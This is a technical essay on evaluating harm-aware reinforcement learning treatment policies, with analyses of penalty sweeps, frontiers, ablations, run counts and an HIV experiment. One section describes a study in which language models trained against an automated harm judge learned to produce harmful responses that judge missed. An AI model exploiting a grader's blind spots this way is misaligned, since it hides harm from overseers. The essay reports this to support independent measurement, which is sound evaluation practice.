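Kubo and colleagues explain that, with randomised policies, the attainable combinations form a convex shape, so the frontier has no dents that could hide a policy such as B. A weighted sum still tends to find only the corners of that shape. At β = 10, A, C and every mixture of them have the same penalised return, so the weight does not determine which mixture to use. The fitted Q-iteration of Li and colleagues always picks the action with the highest estimate, so it returns a deterministic policy even at this weight. An evaluator can fill in the frontier between the corners afterwards by mixing neighbouring policies from the sweep.

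The decision to allow mixtures is partly ethical. A clinic may refuse to treat two identical patients differently by lottery, even if that improves the averages. In that case, B is the best policy under a limit of 0.2, and the designer needs a method other than a β sweep to find it. Researchers who publish a frontier should therefore state whether it includes randomised policies.

### The linear sweep of Li and colleagues

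Li and colleagues trained policies with several penalty weights on their two synthetic treatment problems, repeating each simulation 100 times. The last column of the table below gives the return lost per unit of harm avoided, relative to the row above.

| Policy in the linear problem | Return | Average harm | Return lost per unit of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-unaware | 2.304 | 0.126 | – |
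| β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 | 0.7 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 | 8.9 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 | 87 |
| β = 0.7 | 1.402 | 0.043 | No harm avoided |
| β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 | No harm avoided |
| Random treatment | 1.548 | 0.134 | – |
| Behaviour policy | 1.249 | 0.133 | – |

The smallest penalty removes 44% of the harm and lowers the return by less than 2%. After that, the return lost per unit of harm removed rises steeply. The figure of 87 is imprecise because the harm results have only three decimals, but any value between about 70 and 116 would be poor compared with the earlier steps. Increasing β from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the return by another 0.731 points with no visible reduction in harm, so the policy at 0.5 dominates those at 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.7 the return is lower than that of random treatment, and at 0.9 it is also lower than that of the behaviour policy. The return falls by more than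 half over this range, although Li and colleagues write that a stronger penalty "slightly reduces the outcome".

The need to avoid harm cannot explain returns that low. In the linear problem, treatment makes a person worse off at that step only if their state is above zero. A policy that treats only people whose state is below zero therefore does no harm, and its average outcome is at least 0.3 at every step. Random treatment averages about 0.275 once people's states settle. With exact harm rates and perfect training, the learned policy's return could not fall below the harmless policy's at any β, because the harmless policy would then have the higher penalised return. The results at 0.7 and 0.9 therefore point to errors in the harm estimates or in training.

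### The nonlinear sweep

| Policy in the nonlinear problem | Return | Average harm | Return lost per unit of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-unaware | 3.780 | 0.096 | – |
| β = 0.6 | 3.741 | 0.067 | 1.3 |
| β = 0.7 | 3.572 | 0.048 | 8.9 |
| β = 0.8 | 3.425 | 0.038 | 14.7 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.380 | 0.035 | 15 |
| Random treatment | 2.799 | 0.079 | – |
| Behaviour policy | 2.783 | 0.099 | – |

This sweep looks more like a real trade-off. Harm falls at every step, each step loses more return per unit of harm reduction than the one before, and the return stays well above that of random treatment. The step to β = 0.6 achieves nearly half of the total harm reduction for about a tenth of the total loss of return. Li and colleagues give no results between 0 and 0.6, so the frontier has the least detail where reducing harm loses the least return. The ratio for the last step is uncertain, since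 a harm reduction of 0.003 could be anything from 0.002 to 0.004 before rounding.

The ratios are useful for comparing steps within a sweep, but their absolute size has no simple meaning because harm is averaged per decision, while the reported returns appear to be totals over time. The printed formula for the return also divides by the number of steps, but the reported returns are far too large to be averages of outcomes that are mostly below 1.

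If an evaluator measures harm exactly as training penalises it, the ratios can also be used to check the training. For two optimal policies with different penalty weights, the return lost per unit of harm avoided must lie between the two weights. If it were below the smaller weight, the safer policy would score better under that weight too, and if it were above the larger weight, the riskier policy would score better under that one too. The ratio for the policies trained with β = 0.6 and β = 0.7 should therefore lie between those values, but it is 8.9 in the table.

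That discrepancy does not prove that training failed, because training penalises the harm rate while the tables show the average size of losses. In the linear problem, a person at X = 0.02 loses only 0.012 points from treatment and a person at X = 1 loses 0.6, but the penalty is β for both. Training can therefore give up return to avoid losses that barely affect the reported harm. Li and colleagues also provide a version of the penalty based on the harm value, which would match the reported measure better. Reporting the discounted harm rate alongside the average loss would let readers check whether training reduced the harm rate.

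### What the average-harm figures measure

The average-harm figures in both tables may not measure the harm the policies caused, because the printed formula leaves out the action the policy chose. If the code follows that formula, a policy could lower its average-harm figure by leading people into states where treatment is less damaging, but not by withholding treatment from someone the treatment would hurt.

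Two of the linear results fit the printed formula. If the missing term were included, a policy that had learned not to treat people above zero would score zero, but the reported figure levels off at 0.043. The behaviour policy also scores about the same as random treatment, although it treats people above zero more often and so should do more harm. This evidence is not conclusive, because imperfect training could also leave some harm. The omission may be a misprint, and the paper does not show what the code computed.

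The labels in the linear experiment are also inconsistent. The main figures show a harm-aware policy with β = 0.5. In the supplementary results for 1,000 people, this policy has a return of 2.264 and an average harm of 0.070, which match the β = 0.1 row of the sweep. The β = 0.5 row has a return of 1.712 and an average harm of 0.043. Depending on which label is right, a penalty weight of 0.5 reduces the return by either 2% or 26%. We can't make the same comparison for the nonlinear experiment, because its main figures use β = 1.0 and the sweep stops at 0.9.

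### Ranking groups by gain and possible harm

For a single decision, an evaluator can trace the frontier without training a policy for each β. Scauda and colleagues, writing in August 2026, start from the treatment that each group of people currently receives. They rank the possible changes by a priority score:

priority score = average gain from the group's best treatment / worst-case harm from the change

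The worst-case harm is the upper bound described earlier. For a good-or-bad outcome, it is the lower of the current treatment's success rate and the best treatment's failure rate. The policy switches groups in order of their scores until the total worst-case harm reaches the limit. If switching the whole of the next group would exceed the limit, the policy switches a random part of it.

A group's score is also a penalty weight, the value of β at which switching the group's treatment stops being worthwhile. A switch is worthwhile when its gain exceeds β times its worst-case harm. Each group has a fixed score because one group's treatment does not affect another's result. This no longer holds in a sequence of decisions, where each treatment changes later states.

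Scauda and colleagues illustrate the method with two groups and three treatments, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The six combinations of group and current treatment are equally common. Treatment 1 is best for group 1 and treatment 2 is best for group 2, so four of the six combinations can be improved.

| Change | Success rate before and after | Gain | Worst-case harm | Priority score | Rank by gain | Rank by score |
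|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, from 0 to 1 | 15% to 65% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Group 1, from 2 to 1 | 20% to 65% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Group 2, from 0 to 2 | 55% to 95% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 2, from 1 to 2 | 65% to 95% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Group 2 gains less, but its best treatment fails only 5% of the time, so switching to it can harm at most 5% of the people who switch. If the limit is one harmed person in 60, ranking by score allows everyone in group 2 to switch, which raises the overall success rate by 11.7 percentage points. Ranking by gain reaches the same limit after two thirds of the people in the first row have switched, which raises the overall success rate by only 5.6 points.

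The ranking also depends on how the evaluator assumes the outcomes are paired. Assuming the two outcomes are not negatively correlated makes the worst-case harm smaller, and the option of moving group 1 off treatment 0 rises from third place to second.

The policy never moves people to a treatment of intermediate quality in this example. Moving group 1 from treatment 0 to treatment 2 would gain 5 points, while moving it to treatment 1 would gain 50 and could harm the same number of people. Scauda and colleagues prove that skipping intermediate treatments is optimal whenever outcomes are either good or bad and the evaluator allows every possible pairing. This result can fail for other outcomes. For example, a treatment that gives everybody 1 point may be safer than one that gives 60% of people 2 points and the rest nothing.

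### A breast cancer trial

Scauda and colleagues applied the score to I-SPY2, a continuing trial that compares several breast cancer treatments given before surgery. They used records of 987 patients in ten treatment arms, including a shared control arm, and divided the patients into four subtypes by hormone receptor and HER2 status. The outcome was pathologic complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remained at surgery.

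The raw response rates show how the score can change the order for patients in the control arm:

| Subtype | Control | Best arm in the data | Gain | Worst-case harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative | 16 of 85 | 19 of 29 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 2.5 |
| Hormone receptor-negative, HER2-positive | 5 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| Hormone receptor-positive, HER2-positive | 3 of 19 | 18 of 35 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.3 |

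The second row has a larger gain than the third but a lower score, because more of its control patients responded and so had a response to lose. Scauda and colleagues also allowed for uncertainty by sorting combinations of subtype and arm into tiers. The top tier contained only triple-negative patients in the control arm when ranked by average gain, but three control groups when ranked by the worst-case score. The researchers suggest that regulators could use such tiers, after clinical review, to decide which treatments to discontinue for a subtype.

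The data are too sparse for a reliable ranking. One combination has only four patients, and in simulations with the trial's own group sizes, the estimated top three or top six contained only about half of the correct groups. The tiers also use a lenient standard, in which one combination outranks another if its score is more than 70% likely to be higher. I-SPY2 changed its assignment probabilities as results came in and used finer biomarker groups than these four, so the raw rates may not reflect the treatments' effects. Scauda and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and warn against using it as clinical advice. The outcome also leaves out side effects, and a limit on total harm still allows most of that harm to fall on one subtype.

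### Reporting the frontier

An evaluator should publish the return and harm of every policy in a sweep, with uncertainty for both, and not just a weighted score for each setting. In their intensive care benchmark, Bansal and Sharma varied the weight on survival from 0 to 1 and put the rest on length of stay, but reported only the combined score. The weighted importance sampling estimate for the policy that imitates clinicians fell from 0.904 to 0.045 as the weight on survival increased, even though the policy itself had not changed. For a policy that adapts to the weights, a reader cannot tell from the combined score whether the behaviour changed or only the scoring. Many of the intervals were also too wide to rank the methods. For example, one adaptive policy scored 0.899 with an interval 0.768 wide.

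With the full frontier, readers can compare methods at equal harm and at equal return. Suppose a new method in the nonlinear problem had a return of 3.5 and an average harm of 0.048. The β = 0.7 policy has the same harm and a return of 3.572, so the new method's return is 0.072 lower. An evaluator can also match the return of 3.5 by mixing the policies at β = 0.7 and 0.8 in about equal parts, which gives a harm of about 0.043, again better than the new method. If two frontiers cross, one method is better under a strict harm limit and the other under a loose one, and an evaluator who tested only one β would see only one of those results.

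The frontier should also include the harm-unaware policy and the reference policy, because mixtures of the two are a simple baseline. If a clinic gives half of its patients the harm-unaware policy and the rest the reference treatment, it halves the average harm and keeps half of the increase in return over the reference, without any harm-aware training. In the three-policy example, B also halves A's harm but has a lower return than this mixture, so the reduction in harm is not a good reason to choose B if the clinic can randomise. Li and colleagues do not report the return of a policy that never treats, so readers cannot make this comparison for their simulations.

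## Designing a fair comparison between policies

Li and colleagues compare their harm-aware policy with the harm-unaware policy, the behaviour policy and a policy that chooses actions at random. A fuller evaluation would include several more policies, because each comparison tests something different.

| Comparison policy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same learner without the penalty | What does the penalty change? |
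| Behaviour policy | Is the new policy better than past decisions? |
| Random actions | Did training achieve anything? |
| Reference action every time | What return is possible without any harm? |
| Fewer treatments, chosen at random | Does the policy avoid the right treatments, or just treat less? |
| Risk-averse or constrained learner | Would a simpler form of safety work as well? |
| Best achievable policy (simulation only) | How much return does imperfect training lose? |

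The reference action does no harm by definition, so always taking it gives an upper limit on the return lost by avoiding all harm. For the four patients, prescribing medication twice has a return of 25, compared with 30 for the harm-unaware policy, so avoiding all harm loses at most 5 points. A harm-aware policy with a return below 25 would be worse than prescribing medication twice, because it could not do less harm. The loss from avoiding all harm can be smaller than this limit. In the linear problem of Li and colleagues, for example, treating only people whose state is below zero also does no step-by-step harm and has a higher return than never treating.

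*ALPACA* (2026), a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, includes a no-medication baseline. Its simulated patients have an average total reward of −17.81 without medication and −13.72 under a policy that imitates clinicians. The trained policies do better than both. Readers need the no-medication figure to tell whether the clinicians' treatment helped.

### Treating less, or treating the right people

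A policy that randomly cancels some treatments serves the same purpose as the mixtures described earlier. Cancelling half of the treatments at random halves both the expected harm and the average gain, so a harm-aware policy that halves the harm is better only if it keeps more than half of the gain. When there are several decisions, cancelling a treatment also changes later states, so the evaluator has to simulate or estimate the result.

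*Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) uses a similar baseline for average outcomes, comparing a rule with one that treats the same proportion of people at random. If a treatment adds 2 points on average, treating a random half of the population adds 1 point per person. A rule that treats half and adds 0.9 points per person is better than treating nobody but worse than choosing whom to treat at random. If the treatment is harmful on average, the best random rule treats nobody.

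An evaluator can include constrained learners in the comparison to test whether a method needs to account for individual harm at all. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learners on simulated robot tasks with a limit on safety costs. The learner that ignored costs stayed within the limit in 12% of tasks, and one that subtracted costs from the reward did so in 50%. A learner that adjusted its penalty during training reached 96%, but it had the highest reward among the safe methods in only 2 of 24 tasks. These costs measure broken limits rather than individual harm, so an evaluator comparing such learners with a harm-aware policy has to measure return and individual harm for all of them, as Vaskov and colleagues did for the rover and tractor-trailer.

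In simulation, the evaluator can also calculate the best achievable policy. The synthetic problems of Li and colleagues have a single state variable and known equations, so a program could divide the state into a fine grid and find the best policy for each β almost exactly. The gap between that policy and the trained one would measure the training error. The evaluator could then calculate the best policy that also uses traits the learner cannot observe. For the four patients, using these traits raises the best return from 30 to 39, and no learning algorithm could recover those 9 points from the recorded state.

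### Testing the harm estimate

A harm penalty may reduce harm simply because it makes the policy choose treatment less often. To test whether the harm estimates contribute anything more, the evaluator can run an ablation, retraining the policy with altered estimates.

The simplest ablation subtracts the same amount from every treated record, chosen so that the resulting policy treats as often as the harm-aware one. If the two policies also have the same return and harm, the individual estimates added nothing. The four-patient example could not show a difference because surgery harms half of the patients at both steps, so the penalty is already constant.

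Another ablation shuffles the harm estimates among records with the same action. This preserves their average and spread but breaks their link to the patient's state. With enough data, the regression averages out the shuffled penalties, so the result should be close to that of a constant penalty. A large difference between the two would suggest that noise in the penalties is affecting training.

The evaluator can also replace the estimates of scatter with a single value for everyone. In the formula of Li and colleagues, the harm rate depends on the average gain from treatment divided by the scatter in the difference between outcomes. If that scatter is similar in every state, the harm rate in effect depends only on the average gain, and the penalty mainly gives extra weight to immediate effects. If a single value produces nearly the same policies as the original estimates, the method is not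 using differences in individual risk.

In simulation, training a policy on the true harm rate shows how much errors in the estimated rate matter. The test is too easy if simulated people in the same state all respond the same way.

Finally, an evaluator can compare penalising the harm rate with penalising the harm value. The same β means something different for each penalty, so the evaluator should compare policies with equal returns and report both measures of harm. Which penalty is better may depend on the task, as it did for Vaskov and colleagues.

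### Tuning and choosing a policy

A method can also win because its developers tuned it more carefully. Tomilin and colleagues adjusted one setting that limits how much a policy can change in a single update, which is unrelated to how the methods handle safety. On a block-pushing task, this raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a fourth.

Vaskov and colleagues tuned the settings for all ten constraints as a group. This prevents them from giving their own method extra tuning, but the shared settings may still suit some constraints better than others. An alternative is to tune each method separately, with the same number of attempts and the same data.

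A sweep over β gives the harm-aware method several chances to score well, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. The evaluator should therefore choose the policy using one group of patients and test it on another. *Using Propensity Scores to Develop and Evaluate Treatment Rules with Observational Data* (2019) explains that when a rule is evaluated on the data used to develop it, fitting noise in that data improves its score. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends testing on records that were not used for tuning, and asks researchers to document the policies they rejected.

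If a policy got worse towards the end of training, Vaskov and colleagues went back to its checkpoints (versions saved during training) and chose the one with the fewest violations, and then the highest success rate. The lowest violation count among many checkpoints is partly luck, so a checkpoint chosen this way needs to be tested on cases that weren't used to select it.

Some methods also vary widely from one checkpoint to the next. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) measured this over the last 20 checkpoints of each run. The typical standard deviation within a run was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for two versions of DQN, a standard neural-network method, and at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. Averaging over several checkpoints gives a steadier comparison, but a clinic would use only one checkpoint and needs to know how that one performs.

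### Patients, datasets and training runs

Results vary for at least three reasons. Patients respond differently to the same policy. A different sample of records would have produced a different policy. Training again on the same records can also produce a different policy, because the network's initial values and the order of the data are random.

Pairing reduces the first kind of variation. The evaluator tests both policies on the same patients, with the same random disturbances in simulation, and analyses the difference for each patient. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 under both policies and a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of about 4.5. With two separate groups of patients, it is about 14.1, so the paired test needs a tenth as many patients per policy.

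*ALPACA* tests every policy on the same 1,000 starting patients and reports p-values below 0.001. Its paired tests account for differences between simulated patients, but not for how much a policy would change if retrained. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* likewise uses the standard deviation across patients for some of its results, which measures variation between patients rather than the reliability of training.

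More runs on one dataset cannot remove the variation between datasets. If each trained policy is tested on the same P patients, a simple approximation for the variance of the average result is

variance = s_D²/D + s_R²/(D × R) + s_P²/P

where D is the number of datasets, R is the number of training runs on each, and s_D, s_R and s_P are the standard deviations due to datasets, runs and patients. Suppose s_D and s_R are both 0.05, s_P is 1 and there are 10,000 test patients. Ten runs on one dataset give a standard error of 0.053. One run on each of ten datasets gives 0.024, with the same number of training runs. With real records, researchers usually have only one dataset, but they can approximate new ones by resampling patients and repeating the whole procedure, including the harm estimation.

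### How many runs are enough?

The answer depends on the size of the difference. For a comparison of two methods with equal spread, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% level is

runs per method = 15.7 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this kind of calculation to runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, compared with 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain.

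Tomilin and colleagues measured how much adding runs reduces uncertainty. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. They chose ten runs, although the hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30%. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from a few runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable.

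The formula for the confidence interval also matters when there are few runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is accurate for large samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the t-distribution, which replaces 1.96 with 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. Because results are often skewed, it also recommends bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the runs.

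Comparing averages without any interval is much worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites work by Agarwal and colleagues on Atari games, in which such comparisons with five runs per game produced false improvements more than half of the time. We should expect about this rate if researchers declare the higher-scoring method the winner, since one of two equally good methods will almost always score higher. Agarwal and colleagues propose the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes average performance easier to compare but summarises harm poorly, because the dropped runs may include the most dangerous policies. An evaluator who uses it should also report the worst runs.

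### Two meanings of "±"

Li and colleagues repeat each simulation 100 times and report the results as a mean with a "±". The spread differs about tenfold between two sets of results with the same 1,000 people and the same means.

| Return | Results by sample size | Results by penalty weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, harm-unaware | 2.304 ± 0.025 | 2.304 ± 0.002 |
| Linear, behaviour policy | 1.249 ± 0.017 | 1.249 ± 0.002 |
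| Nonlinear, harm-unaware | 3.780 ± 0.070 | 3.780 ± 0.007 |
| Nonlinear, behaviour policy | 2.783 ± 0.038 | 2.783 ± 0.004 |

The paper calls the first spread a standard deviation but does not define the second. Judging by the numbers, the second is probably a standard error, since the standard error of an average over 100 runs is the standard deviation divided by √100, or 10.

If the ± values are standard errors, policies trained with a strong penalty vary widely between repetitions. In the linear problem, the return at β = 0.9 is 0.981 ± 0.031, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.31, compared with about 0.03 at β = 0.1. Two repetitions at β = 0.9 could easily produce policies with returns of 0.7 and 1.3. This variation adds to the evidence that training errors contributed to the low returns at high β.

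In the nonlinear sweep, raising β from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the return by 0.045. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for that reduction is −0.002 to 0.092, so the data are also consistent with no loss. Detecting a loss of this size reliably would take about 220 repetitions per setting. If both settings used the same simulated datasets, paired differences could give a narrower interval.

More data did not always make the policies more consistent. Increasing the sample from 100 to 2,000 people reduced the harm-aware policy's standard deviation from 0.083 to 0.020 in the linear problem, but only from 0.149 to 0.143 in the nonlinear one. The behaviour policy's standard deviation in the nonlinear problem fell from 0.119 to 0.027. This policy needs no training, so its spread comes from the sample of people and random events. Most of the harm-aware policy's remaining spread in the nonlinear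 problem probably comes from differences between the trained policies.

### Intervals for return and harm

The evaluator should report an interval for the difference in return and another for the difference in harm, because the policies' separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. For example, if two independent estimates of return differ by 3 and each has a standard error of 1, their 95% intervals overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 5.8.

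Researchers should claim that a policy reduces harm with little loss of return only if the interval for the change in harm lies entirely below zero and the interval for the change in return excludes any loss larger than a limit set in advance. If they compare many penalty weights and highlight the best result, they also need to correct for the number of comparisons.

These intervals cover only sampling error. The evaluator can recompute them for each plausible outcome correlation, or use bounds. In their certified comparisons, Alif and colleagues are similarly cautious about treatments with too little data.

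### Measuring harm separately from training

A policy trained to lower one harm estimate may learn to exploit that estimate's errors, so the evaluator needs a separate measure of harm. Tan and colleagues evaluate their sepsis policies on clinical outcomes independent of the training objective to avoid a similar problem, which they call "reward circularity".

In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (November 2026), Lee, Moon and colleagues trained language models to avoid harmful responses, mostly using scores from Jev, an automated judge that estimates the probability that a response would help to cause harm. They measured harm separately with two other automated judges, which played no part in the training. These judges looked for harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed as safe.

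When the reward was based directly on Jev's probability, one of the separate judges found that such responses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts in the main run. Their share of the remaining harm rose, however, because training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than it removed these responses. An evaluator who looked only at that share could have concluded that the problem was growing.

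With Jev's probability rounded to pass or fail, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. The training would still have looked like a success if judged only by HarmBench, a standard safety test, where the success rate of harmful requests fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

The separate judges were not fully reliable either. When Lee and colleagues used a third judge, WildGuard, for training, missed harm rose significantly in one run according to one of the two separate judges, but barely changed according to the other. One separate judge flagged some confidently passed responses, but human reviewers considered only 13.3% of these harmful and often disagreed with each other. Even stronger language models caught only one of ten responses that humans had labelled harmful and Jev had confidently passed, so using a different model does not guarantee different errors. Each main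 condition also had only two runs, and the intervals came from resampling prompts, so they do not include variation between runs.

All of these judges measure how harmful a text is. They do not measure counterfactual harm, which would require comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened after a different response. The study supports keeping the measuring instrument out of training, but provides no evidence about how well a harm penalty protects patients. For a treatment policy, the separate instrument could be a paired rollout in simulation. With patient records, it could be a different type of harm model fitted to other patients, though the limits described earlier would apply.

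### Testing a policy on new patients

Before a prospective study begins, researchers should set the reference action, the outcome and its time limit, the largest acceptable harm and the rule for stopping early. Otherwise, they could choose the reference or the outcome that makes the policy look safest.

The stopping rule has to use quantities that researchers can observe. Suppose each patient's outcome is either good or bad, and the limit is harm to 5% of patients. If 80% of patients do well under the reference policy and 70% under the new one, the new policy harms at least 10%, so the study should stop once researchers have established such a gap. Showing that a policy meets the limit is harder, because even a policy with better average results may harm many people. But if 97% do well under the new policy, it can harm at most 3%. The rule must also account for repeated checks, because five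 equally spaced tests at the 5% level have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm when the policies are equally good.

A shadow deployment runs the policy on current patients without showing its recommendations to clinicians. It can show whether the data arrive in time, how often the policy disagrees with clinicians and how often it recommends a rare treatment. Because patients still receive their usual care, it can't show directly whether following the policy would help or harm them. It also can't show how clinicians would respond to the advice.

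A randomised trial can measure the effect on average outcomes, but gives only a range for individual harm. *A Comprehensive Framework for the Evaluation of Individual Treatment Rules* (2022) distinguishes two versions of such a trial. In one, patients in the experimental group always receive the recommended treatment, while in the other, their doctors see the recommendation and decide whether to follow it. The second version tests the policy together with the doctors' decisions to override it, so a good result might come from doctors rejecting its worst advice. Zhao recommends recording these overrides and deciding in advance what would lead a hospital to withdraw the policy or test it again.

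A trial that compares harm-aware and harm-unaware policies may need many patients, because the two policies often recommend the same treatment. If they disagree about 20% of patients, the average difference in outcomes across everyone is only a fifth as large as the difference among those patients. Detecting it takes about 25 times as many participants as a trial of only those patients would need. Researchers can instead randomise only the patients about whom the policies disagree, at the first decision where the recommendations differ.

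A crossover trial gives each person both treatments at different times, in random order, usually with a break between them. This is the closest a study can come to observing both potential outcomes, but the person's condition may change between periods. If symptoms vary from month to month, about half the participants will do worse on a new drug by chance, even if it has the same effect as the old one. Repeating each treatment several times helps separate a lasting difference in response from this variation. The design suits stable conditions and treatments whose effects wear off. It can't measure deaths or other irreversible outcomes, and it is poorly suited to long treatment policies, because the first policy may change the patient's condition before the second starts.

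## A reported improvement examined: the HIV treatment experiment

Li and colleagues applied their method to HIV treatment and reported that the harm penalty cut harm by about 70% while keeping a "comparable level of overall outcome". Their results table has enough detail for readers to check both the reduction in harm and the overall outcome.

### Patients, drugs and outcome

The experiment uses the 8,916 synthetic patients from Health Gym, each with 60 monthly records. People with HIV usually take several drugs together. Li and colleagues defined the action by two columns of the data, one for the base drug combination, with six categories, and one for any added NNRTI, with four categories including "none". An NNRTI is a type of drug that blocks an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself. They split each column's categories in half by code, which produced four actions, and chose action 0 as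 the reference.

They do not name the drugs in each group. If the codes follow the order in which Kuo and colleagues list the categories, the groups are:

| Action | Base combination | Added NNRTI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | One of the first three | Nevirapine or efavirenz |
| 1 | One of the first three | Rilpivirine or none |
| 2 | One of the last three | Nevirapine or efavirenz |
| 3 | One of the last three | Rilpivirine or none |

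The first three base combinations account for 89% of months, and nevirapine and efavirenz together for 9.5%. Action 1 therefore covers at least 79% of months and action 0 at most 9.5%. On this reading, the reference is a group of regimens that few patients took, not "no treatment" or usual care. Li and colleagues give no clinical reason for choosing this reference.

The outcome function comes from Parbhoo, Bogojeska and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Kernel and Model Based Learning for HIV Therapy Selection*, who trained treatment policies on real patient records:

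outcome = 5 + 0.6 log T − 0.2M, if the virus is undetectable

outcome = −0.7 log V + 0.6 log T − 0.2M, otherwise

V is the viral load (copies of the virus per millilitre of blood), T is the count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV attacks), and M is the number of mutations in the virus. The bonus for undetectable virus matters most. A patient whose viral load rises from undetectable to 50 copies loses 6.2 points with base-10 logarithms or 7.7 with natural ones, while doubling the CD4 count adds at most 0.4.

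The formula does not include side effects, although Li and colleagues present the experiment as addressing a trade-off between "efficacy and toxicity". Parbhoo and colleagues included mutations because mutations can make the virus resistant and cause treatment to fail. Health Gym has no column for mutations, so Li and colleagues presumably dropped that term. "Harm" in this experiment therefore means a lower score for viral load and CD4 count in a given month than the patient would have had under action 0.

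### The reported figures

These are the results for an assumed outcome correlation of ρ = 0, with changes measured against the harm-unaware policy:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate | Change in outcome | Change in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-unaware | 6.063 | 0.268 | – | – |
| Harm-aware, β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 | −0.739 (−12%) | −0.146 (−54%) |
| Harm-aware, β = 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 | −0.951 (−16%) | −0.187 (−70%) |
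| Harm-aware, β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 | −0.968 (−16%) | −0.203 (−76%) |
| Random | 3.360 | 0.339 | – | – |
| Behaviour | 3.345 | 0.383 | – | – |

Li and colleagues claim the 70% reduction for values of β above 3. They tested β = 5 and β = 7 at three values of ρ. Across those six results, harm falls by 58% to 76%, with an average of 68%, so "about 70%" is a fair summary.

The claim that outcomes are "comparable" is more doubtful. The outcome falls by 0.82 to 1.16 points, or 13% to 19%, in the same six results. The percentages mean little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. For example, Parbhoo and colleagues give CD4 counts per millilitre, while Kuo and colleagues give them per microlitre. Changing from microlitres to millilitres would add 4.1 points to every outcome (with natural logarithms) and reduce the 16% loss at β = 5 to 9%, with no change in anyone's health.

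Comparing the loss with the gain over past treatment avoids this problem. The harm-unaware policy scores 2.72 points more than the behaviour policy, and the harm-aware policies with β above 3 keep between 57% and 70% of that gain. If the 0.951 points lost at β = 5 came entirely from patients whose virus rose from undetectable to 50 copies, patients would spend 12 to 15 more months in every 100 with detectable virus, and many doctors would not call that result comparable.

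The harm-aware policies also do worse than expected on the quantity they were trained to maximise. At β = 3 and ρ = 0, subtracting 3 times the harm rate from the outcome gives 4.96 for the harm-aware policy and 5.26 for the harm-unaware one. The harm-unaware policy scores higher in five of the nine combinations of β and ρ. This may be because training used discounted totals over time, while these scores use monthly averages. Errors in training or in the estimates could also explain it.

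### Synthetic patients

Conclusions about drugs depend on whether the generator reproduced their effects, and for HIV there is direct evidence of a problem. Kuo and colleagues trained one policy on the real HIV records and another on the synthetic ones. The policy trained on synthetic data chose one combination containing efavirenz 23.73% of the time, while the policy trained on real data never chose it. The synthetic-data policy chose a combination containing nevirapine 0.02% of the time, compared with 16.90% for the real-data policy. Li and colleagues' four actions would hide this disagreement because both combinations belong to action 2 under the grouping above.

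The download page for the original data, *The Heath Gym Synthetic HIV Dataset*, describes a later version as "much more realistic", especially for training reinforcement learning algorithms. Kuo (2023) released a second version, *The Health Gym v2.0 Synthetic Antiretroviral Therapy (ART) for HIV Dataset*. Li and colleagues cite the paper that describes the original, but both versions have 534,960 records, so the size of the dataset does not confirm which one they used.

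The monthly records also contain less information than they appear to. Viral load is classed as measured in only 21% of months, and CD4 count in 17%. Kuo and colleagues filled the gaps in the real records with the last available value, and the generator was trained on the filled-in records. A value carried forward from March cannot show what a drug did in April, which is a serious limitation for a harm measure that compares outcomes month by month.

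Kuo and colleagues suggest that the real records may also lack important confounders, such as the genome of the virus and whether patients took their drugs as prescribed. If doctors choose different drugs for patients who often miss doses, those drugs will appear less effective than they are.

### An average over single months

To estimate a policy's outcome, Li and colleagues select the records in which the patient received the action the policy would have chosen. They then take a weighted average:

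estimated outcome = Σ (Y / p) / Σ (1 / p)

Y is the recorded outcome and p is the estimated probability of the recorded action. Both sums cover all matching months of all patients. Each weight depends on only one month's decision, and the formula has no discount, although Li and colleagues call the result a "discounted outcome" and train their policies with γ = 0.9. The estimate is therefore an average monthly score in situations that past treatment produced, not the result of following the new policy for five years.

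That difference matters in HIV treatment, because a drug that works now can leave a resistant virus that is harder to treat later. Parbhoo and colleagues compared a policy trained for immediate success with a similar one trained for long-term results. Over five years, the first scored 2.15 and the second 6.74 by weighted importance sampling. Li and colleagues train their policies on later outcomes, but their evaluation could miss the kind of delayed failure that Parbhoo and colleagues found.

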